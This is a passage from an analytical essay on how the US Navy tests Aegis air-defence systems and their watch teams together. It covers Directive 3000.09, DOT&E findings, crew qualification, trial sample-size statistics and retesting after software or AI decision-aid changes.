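But Hodges had much more control than the operator in Elish's argument. He commanded the ship and, in the investigators' view, could have dealt with some of its problems beforehand. The full investigation also described the equipment faults, and the Navy paid to correct them. The public record shows no formal punishment of Hodges, so it is unclear how much of the blame he took.

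A stronger test would be whether anyone faced consequences for accepting, delivering or failing to disclose the faulty software. The Navy could show this without naming anyone by publishing how many people it disciplined, at what level and in which organisations.

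## Testing the crew and the combat system together

Testing should reveal dangerous faults before an engagement. Navies mostly test the equipment and the crew separately. Equipment trials check whether the radar, software and missiles work, and qualification tests assess whether sailors know their jobs. A combined test would check whether those sailors make good decisions with that equipment, especially when part of it is broken.

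A ship could do well in the first two tests and badly in the third. Suppose its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment fails unnoticed 2% of the time. When IFF works, the crew wrongly fires at 0.1% of the friendly aircraft that come close enough to worry them. When it has silently failed, they fire at 20%. The overall rate is about 0.5%, and four-fifths of the mistakes happen during the 2% of the time when IFF is broken. In an equipment trial, IFF would work 98% of the time, and in a simulator course with working IFF, the crew would almost never make a mistake.

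### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The testing section of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. It requires verification that a system meets its specification and validation that it does what its users need. It also requires developmental testing, in which engineers look for design faults, and operational testing under realistic conditions.

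Testers must consider an enemy who adapts and tries to hack the system. They must also consider "unanticipated emergent behavior", such as two doctrine statements that are harmless separately but together cause the system to fire at a friendly jet. If the system includes AI, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifically rules out achieving safety by never engaging. This is sensible, because a ship that never fires cannot shoot down a friendly aircraft but may be sunk. Someone still has to choose the acceptable level, and the directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, but none for naval air defence appears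 to be public.

One provision of the directive comes close to requiring a joint test of people and machines. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that its interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. However, this check is part of the senior review, from which most supervised systems defending crewed ships are exempt, and the directive does not specify a combined demonstration for exempt systems.

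The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets operational testing procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A decision aid could therefore come under the manual even if it does not count as a weapon. Testing methods are still developing, and the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

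### Qualification trials and live firing

After a shipyard delivers a destroyer or replaces much of its combat system, the Navy holds combat system ship qualification trials. The crew uses the system to track aircraft and, typically, to fire missiles at target drones. These trials can show that the equipment on that ship works and is connected properly. They are a weaker test of the crew, because the crew knows roughly when the targets will come and has specialist engineers aboard to help with faults.

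The location of a trial also affects the result. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* reports that across 20 live-fire exercises, the distance at which the Aegis radar obtained a firm track varied three- to fourfold with the environment. Temperature and humidity can bend radar waves, so a ship may detect a missile beyond the normal horizon on one day and have blind zones on another.

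American ships came under missile attack in the Red Sea in October 2016. According to the Navy's development centre for surface and mine warfare, which Filipoff quotes, the Navy's best understanding of these effects until then had come from simulations and from firings off Virginia and Southern California. The centre changed its radar and Aegis doctrine after the attacks.

Such conditions can remove most of the time a person has to decide. In the earlier example of a 300 m/s sea-skimming missile, the ship had a track from 25 km, which gave the tactical action officer (TAO) about 37 seconds to act. If the radar cannot hold a firm track until the missile is 16 km away, the TAO has about 7 seconds. A crew that passed its trial under good conditions could therefore act the same way against the same missile in worse conditions and fail.

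Realistic targets are also scarce. Filipoff, writing two years after the Red Sea attacks, found that in about ten years the Navy had launched fewer than 50 targets capable of supersonic sea-skimming flight. He also cites an admiral who said that ships based on the American east coast went almost 13 years without shooting down a supersonic target. The Navy may have improved since, but *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, still found a test plan that needed a target the Navy had not developed.

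Firing a realistic missile straight at a crewed ship is too dangerous, so the Navy uses a remotely controlled former destroyer, the ex-Paul F. Foster, for some close-range tests. Testers can then see how the ship's last defences handle a real approaching target. These are the most realistic tests of the weapons, but testers learn little from them about how a crew would make decisions in combat, because there is no watch team aboard.

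GAO found that the Navy had no clear plan for replacing this ageing ship's capabilities. Losing those capabilities would also make simulations less reliable, because engineers check their computer models against the results of live firings.

### The latest Pentagon reports on Aegis

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a Pentagon office that reviews weapon tests independently of the Navy. The office published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* in March 2026. It distinguishes operational effectiveness, which is whether a system can do its job in combat, from operational suitability, which includes whether the system is reliable enough for a crew to use.

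Capability Package 22-1, a recent version of the Baseline 9 series of Aegis software, was "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and concerns about availability, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. DOT&E's assessment of that version's effectiveness is classified. The office had too little data to judge the effectiveness or suitability of the Baseline 9 series as a whole.

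The office reported continuing problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis Display System. The display problems matter especially for human supervision because a TAO who sees an old track on a frozen screen could make a poor decision even if the rest of the system has the correct data. The public report does not describe individual faults, so it does not show that this has happened.

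In March 2025 testers went aboard the cruiser USS Chosin. In some tracking exercises, Chosin and the destroyer USS Mustin shared radar measurements over the Cooperative Engagement Capability network. The exercises exposed problems in both the Aegis combat system and the network. Mechanical and electrical faults elsewhere in the cruiser then shortened the test.

There is less evidence on Baseline 10, the newest version of Aegis. The Navy received the first destroyer with it, USS Jack H. Lucas, in June 2023 but does not expect to finish operational testing until fiscal year 2028. The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* describes a March 2024 test in which the ship used a simulated interceptor against a ballistic missile target. Problems with the radar and combat system prevented testers from collecting much of the data they wanted.

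A simulated interceptor lets a crew practise the engagement up to launch and tests whether the system can calculate a shot, but not whether a real missile would have hit. DOT&E counts a simulated engagement of a manoeuvring hypersonic missile among Aegis's demonstrated capabilities.

The Navy's expected date for finishing tests of the Baseline 9 variants slipped from the 2025 financial year in the earlier report to 2027 in the later one. Neither a TAO nor an outsider can look up a well-tested failure rate for the version on the ship. "Insufficient data" does not mean that Aegis is ineffective, and crews have used it successfully in the Red Sea.

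GAO blames some of these delays on competition for ships, which also have to deploy, train and undergo repairs. Crews may therefore learn a new ship's limitations on its first deployment. Officials from the organisations that train and equip the Navy's crews told GAO that they had little contact with the test planners and could not ensure that tests reflected current threats. GAO recommended giving the fleet consistent representation in test planning, but the Navy disagreed.

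### Qualifying the crew

An officer normally qualifies as a tactical action officer (TAO) after standing more junior watches, taking courses and satisfying the captain. *War is Not Fought in a Vacuum* (Timberlake, 2021) describes a nine-week course for Aegis TAOs that the Navy introduced in 2021 at Dahlgren, Virginia. The course's commander said earlier missile defence classes had been 80% technical and 20% tactical. In the new course, students spent at least 80% of their time fighting simulated battles in a mock combat information centre (CIC).

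The course began with single threats and moved on to identifying contacts as friendly, neutral, suspect or hostile. Students then fought in larger groups of ships, defended against ballistic missiles and managed friendly aircraft. In the final scenarios, instructors put them in unfavourable weather, geography and tactical positions, and graded them as basic, intermediate, advanced or master. The 2021 version was built around Baseline 9, so a graduate posted to a Baseline 10 destroyer would probably have had more to learn. The Navy may have changed the course since then.

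This training is more demanding than learning to counter one missile at a time in good weather, but the published description does not mention silent IFF faults or bad automated advice. Students also filled the supporting posts while classmates played the TAO and three coordinators. On a real ship, the TAO would depend on enlisted operators he or she might barely know. Aboard the USS Vincennes, an enlisted operator reported the false altitude.

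Officers must also keep their skills current. The surface force sets minimum proficiency requirements for several watches, including the TAO, the CIC watch officer and the combat systems officer of the watch, but the details are not public. The identification operator and missile console operator are not among those watches, although other training rules may cover them.

Finally, a strike group trains together before it deploys. Ships first practise alone, then with each other, and then in a large exercise with the carrier and its aircraft. A senior commander then certifies the group. The large exercise is the closest existing test of the whole arrangement, because real crews have to exchange real data with other ships. But it has to cover everything from submarines to refuelling, so any one TAO may face only a few ambiguous aircraft.

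### Why a certified crew can still fail

A certificate records how one team performed on one date with the equipment it had then. If sailors spend two years in a post, about a quarter of a 12-person watch team will have been replaced six months after certification. The equipment may also be in worse condition in combat than it was during certification. The USS Gettysburg's crew had completed certification, but much of the planned training with the rest of its strike group had not taken place.

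A short assessment can also miss a serious weakness by chance. A team that makes a wrong engagement, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft, in 10% of hard cases has about a 35% chance of getting through ten such cases without one. An assessor who saw those ten good decisions could reasonably certify the team.

Certifying officers could reduce the first problem by recording which software version the team used, which watchstanders took part and which faults they practised. A captain could then see that the team had never trained with degraded IFF, or that its identification supervisor had since left, and decide what to practise next.

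### A joint trial

Researchers could test decisions by putting complete watch teams in a simulator that runs the ship's actual combat software. Each trial would last about 20 minutes and include ordinary traffic, incoming missiles and one friendly aircraft that seemed hostile. The simulator would record the true identity of every contact, so researchers could score the team's decisions afterwards.

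They would insert four problems without telling the team which one to expect:

| Problem | What the researchers do | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent IFF failure | Suppress replies from some friendly aircraft without a warning on the display | Test IFF on known friendly aircraft, or ask the carrier about the contact |
| Wrong AI recommendation | Make the decision aid label a returning jet as a missile | Notice that its speed, height or route does not fit, and reject the advice |
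| Conflicting orders | Have the strike group call "hold fire" on a contact that the captain has ordered the team to engage | Stop the shot, tell the captain and settle the conflict |
| Loss of the decision aid | Switch it off during a raid | Continue with manual procedures and keep track of the threats |

Each type of inserted problem should also appear in trials where holding fire would be a mistake. For example, the silent contact should be a missile in some trials with failed IFF, and the aid should label a missile as a friendly aircraft in some trials with bad advice. Otherwise a team could score perfectly by refusing to shoot whenever something seemed odd. Researchers should also include trials with no inserted problem, because a team that expects a fault every time will check far more than it would at sea.

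The teams would fight some trials without the aid, some with it acting only if they approve, and some with it acting unless they veto. The order should vary between teams, since almost everyone improves with practice. Comparing only trained users of the aid with untrained crews would confuse the effect of the software with that of the training.

Four measurements would cover the main results:

- **Wrong engagements**, as a share of friendly aircraft that the team had to assess.
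- **Missed threats**, as a share of all real threats, including those the team engaged too late to stop.
- **Decision time**, from when the necessary information first appears to when the team acts.
- **Justified overrides**, as a share of wrong recommendations.

Researchers should report how often the team runs out of time, because average decision time can be misleading. In the earlier example, a person had about 14 seconds to act against a 500 m/s missile. If a team takes 11 seconds on average but 16 seconds for one decision in five, one missile in five gets past the planned intercept point.

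An override counts as justified only if the team had a good reason for it at the time. Suppose the system wrongly recommends firing on a jet, and the TAO rejects the recommendation because of a mistake about the jet's altitude. The jet survives, but the same mistake could cause a disaster next time. Researchers would need the voice recordings and console data to tell good judgement from luck. They should also count correct recommendations that the team rejects, because people in automation experiments have rejected correct advice as well as followed wrong advice.

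### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Navy wants to be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong engagements is below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The Navy needs that chance to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ 299

It would take 299 trials without a wrong engagement to show with 95% confidence that a crew's rate of wrong engagements is below 1%. Thirty clean trials would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 9.5%. A crew with a true rate of 1% would complete thirty clean trials 74% of the time.

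A crew with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing the 299-trial test without an error. The Navy could allow one error, but would then need 473 trials for the same confidence. Researchers must choose which test to use before they begin, because adding trials only after seeing an error gives a bad crew another chance to pass.

At 20 minutes each, 300 trials take 100 hours. A single team could do them, but the result would describe only that team, which would also become unusually practised. Using 30 teams for ten trials each gives a better estimate for the fleet than using ten teams for 30 each, because trials by the same team resemble each other.

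A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per team and *r* is the correlation between results from the same team. If *r* is 0.1, 300 trials split among ten teams provide about as much information as 77 independent trials, and if no errors occur, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3.8%. Splitting them among 30 teams is equivalent to about 158 independent trials and lowers the limit to about 1.9%. Neither plan meets the 1% target, although both would if the trials were independent.

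Measuring how people respond to bad advice is harder. If a team approves 4 of 20 wrong recommendations, its observed approval rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 44%, so the team could be fairly careful or could accept nearly half of the wrong advice. If another team approved 8 of 20, the two teams could still be equally good, because equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

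Researchers would need about 60 wrong recommendations to estimate a rate near 20% to within 10 percentage points. They could not give the team all 60 in a row, because the team would learn to distrust the aid. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, researchers would need 1,200 recommendations to include 60 wrong ones.

Comparing two arrangements also takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an aid reduces wrong engagements from 10% to 5%, researchers need about 435 trials with the aid and 435 without it. If the scenarios are hard enough that the rates are 40% and 20%, they need about 80 of each. Researchers can therefore use very hard scenarios to find out which display or mode works better in fewer trials, although crews will make mistakes more often in them than on an ordinary day.

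Even a 1% error rate in hard cases may be too high. If one friendly flight in 200 becomes a hard case, that rate would mean one wrong engagement in 20,000 flights, which is close to the record of the Patriot batteries in Iraq. Before accepting 1%, the Navy would need to estimate how often hard cases occur, which it could do from recordings of ordinary patrols as well as battles.

### What simulators miss

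Only a simulator could safely provide hundreds of trials, but its results depend on what its designers knew to include. If they based its radar on firings off Virginia, the false tracks and detection ranges may differ from those in the Red Sea. If they assumed that every friendly jet appears with the right label, the simulator would not reproduce the kind of fault that misled the Gettysburg's crew, and teams would practise with equipment that works better than their own.

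The simulation tools for Baseline 10 are unfinished. According to DOT&E, the Navy is building a Combat System Test Bed, a set of models of the ship's weapons and sensors, and expects to complete in the 2028 financial year the checks needed to use it for Baseline 10. Until then, a good simulated result could come from an error in the model rather than from good software.

People also behave differently in a simulator. They know that nobody will die, that something will probably happen within the next 20 minutes, and that an instructor is watching. A tactical action officer (TAO) six hours into an uneventful watch has to notice the first sign of an attack without expecting one. Researchers could make some sessions much longer, including some in which almost nothing happens, but they cannot ethically make sailors believe that a missile is about to kill them.

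Some trials therefore need to take place at sea. A real jet could approach on a planned route while another ship shared the jet's track over Link 16 and the team went through the engagement without firing. Researchers could then run the same scenario in the simulator and compare the results. If the team took 12 seconds in the simulator and 25 at sea because nobody could hear the report, the simulator would be underestimating decision times. To avoid a repeat of the drill in which the USS Saratoga fired at an ally, the ship would have to physically disable its launchers and tell everyone involved that the engagement was simulated.

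### When a software change requires another test

Directive 3000.09 requires testing to continue after a weapon enters service. Engineers must check that each change has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tests where they can. They must also test each new or altered "operating state", the directive's term for the system's status at a given moment. If a change affects how the system can move between states, testers may have to test the whole system again.

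This last provision fits naval air defence well. Suppose a software update lets Aegis go directly from standby to automatic firing, without stopping at an intermediate setting as it used to. Both settings are familiar and may work perfectly, but the crew has lost a step at which somebody could notice a mistake. Near Karbala, a Patriot crew launched a missile by making a launcher ready, so testers should test the transitions between settings as well as the settings themselves.

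The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment. A ship that moves from empty ocean to crowded airspace may therefore need more testing even if nobody has changed its software. One possible set of rules would be:

| Change | Check | Repeat the joint trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the format of a maintenance log | Automated tests | No |
| Move altitude to another part of the screen | Automated tests | A short one that measures reading errors and time |
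| Correct the display of encrypted IFF replies | Tests with real aircraft and another ship | The IFF scenarios |
| Retrain the model in a decision aid | Run both versions on the same recordings | Scenarios built from contacts on which they disagree |
| Add a firing mode or a new route to launch | Tests of the whole combat system | All of it |
| Take the same software to different waters | Compare local traffic and radar conditions with those in the trial | The scenarios that no longer match |

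Repeating the whole trial after every update would be impractical. If developers updated an aid every three months, 299 trials of each version would mean nearly 1,200 a year. Researchers could instead reuse some of the old evidence. Suppose the original trials put the rate of wrong engagements below 1%, and the old and new versions give identical outputs for 99.8% of comparable friendly contacts. Even if the crew fired wrongly at every contact on which the versions differed, the new rate would be below 1.2%. The Navy could estimate the share of identical outputs from recordings, without a crew.

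Comparing a new version of the system with the old one on recorded data is a shortcut that works only if the recordings resemble what the ship will meet and the crew sees the same outputs at the same time as before. A new version that gives the same answer five seconds later might pass the comparison and still cause missed threats.

Too much testing can add risk, because ships continue to sail with a fault while engineers test the correction. A patch for faulty IFF could be safer than the existing software even without hundreds of trials. No software is free of risk, so the Navy should compare the patch's risks with those of the version already aboard.

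The Pentagon applied similar reasoning to counter-drone systems in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that stops the services from repeating a weapon safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memorandum covers approvals for counter-drone equipment, not the retesting of Aegis. Its principle is reasonable for a replaced cable or a small correction, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model because engineers may have to test the model to tell whether the change is material.

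Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test software. A reviewer can use these records to find out what changed, but reading code cannot show how a watch team will react to a different recommendation.

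In a June letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revised Directive 3000.09 shortened testing to field weapons faster. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Congress could then ask whether the tests included real watch teams, but it would still depend on the department to run such tests.

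If a captain at first limits a retrained model to ranking contacts, researchers have time to test riskier uses with real watch teams. The captain would need to set an expiry date for this temporary permission, because it can easily become permanent if nobody reviews it.
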